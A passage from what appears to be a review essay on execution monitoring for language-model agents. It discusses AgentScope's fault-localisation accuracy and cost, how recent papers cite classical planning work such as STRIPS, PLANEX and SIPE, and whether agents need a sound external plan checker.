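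These accuracies are too low for a monitor that has to identify a fault by itself, although an approximate location could still help a developer. Both collections contained only failed runs, so the tests could not measure how often AgentScope would raise a false alarm during a successful run. The researchers also did not test whether its diagnoses helped an agent recover.

It is also slow. In a sample of 20 runs, analysing a four-step run took about 25 seconds, and analysing a 120-step run took about 750 seconds. The loop check took the most time, because the number of calls to the language model grows with the square of the number of possible loops. As in *CANDID*, a program could call the language model only when a faster rule finds something suspicious.

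### What the papers cite

These systems use several ideas from older robot programs, but their reference lists cover planning much more than monitoring. Raman and colleagues cite STRIPS, the planning language PDDL and a textbook on planning and acting. They cite David Wilkins as a co-author of PDDL but not for SIPE, and they do not cite PLANEX. They cite a control theory textbook for the idea of correcting a system with feedback.

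Guo and colleagues cite STRIPS, a later version of PDDL and the SHOP planner, but no classical work on execution monitoring. They compare their continuous checks mainly with recent systems that use language models. Bi and colleagues trace their rules to Tony Hoare's 1969 work on proving programs correct and to later work on software debugging, but cite no work on plan monitoring.

Wei draws on scheduling theory and notes that fault-tolerant computer systems have similar recovery procedures. The three levels of recovery are the first formal protocol of this kind for language-model agents that Wei knows of. Shakey used a similar order in 1971, when its action routines were the first to try to fix an error, followed by PLANEX and then STRIPS.

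CAPE therefore took its planning language directly from the older work. Judging by their references, Raman, Guo, Bi and their colleagues developed their monitoring methods independently of PLANEX and SIPE, though they may have read work they didn't cite.

### Do agents need an outside checker?

Subbarao Kambhampati's program PRIAR repaired block-stacking plans in 1990. He and his colleagues now argue that language models can't reliably check their own plans. They think a language model should suggest plans and a sound external checker should test them. A checker is sound if it accepts only plans that work according to its model of the world.

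Several results support the first part of this argument. In Shinn and colleagues' programming experiment, reflection did not help without tests. Without AgentScope's rules, GPT-5.1 identified the faulty step in fewer than 4 per cent of runs on AgentErrata. CAPE, which checks preconditions outside the language model, made nearly all of its plans executable.

But a sound checker's usefulness depends on the conditions it is given. SayCan with perfect preconditions never chose an impossible action, yet people judged fewer than a third of its plans correct. A sound checker would also give wrong results if its world model were wrong, as in the mug example.

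Critics object that nobody can write such descriptions for open-ended tasks. Household tasks are fairly manageable. Spot had 14 types of action, and people could write preconditions once for each type instead of for every object. Research and running a business are harder, because the agent may not know which actions it needs until it sees earlier results. Wei accepts that Graph Harness is unsuitable for tasks such as "Investigate the outage and fix whatever is broken". Raman and colleagues suggest having language models write preconditions to cover more actions, but the checker may then contain the model's mistakes.

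Another objection is that better models will make the checker unnecessary. Repeated actions accounted for a much smaller share of o1's failures than of GPT-4's, and Bi and colleagues note that powerful agents can correct their own early mistakes. In ALFWorld, the changes to the agent program in *HarnessX* also helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 much less than they helped a small model. But a newer model wasn't always better at diagnosis, since GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-4o when judging AgentErrata step by step.

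CAPE and DoReMi can't settle this, because they used language models from 2022 and 2023. A useful test would run current models on the same tasks with and without an outside checker, and count both the failures the checker prevents and the successful runs it interrupts.

A checker does not have to cover the whole task, so the choice is also less stark than the dispute suggests. One line is enough to state that goods must be in storage before someone can stock a machine, even though nobody could list every condition for running a profitable business.
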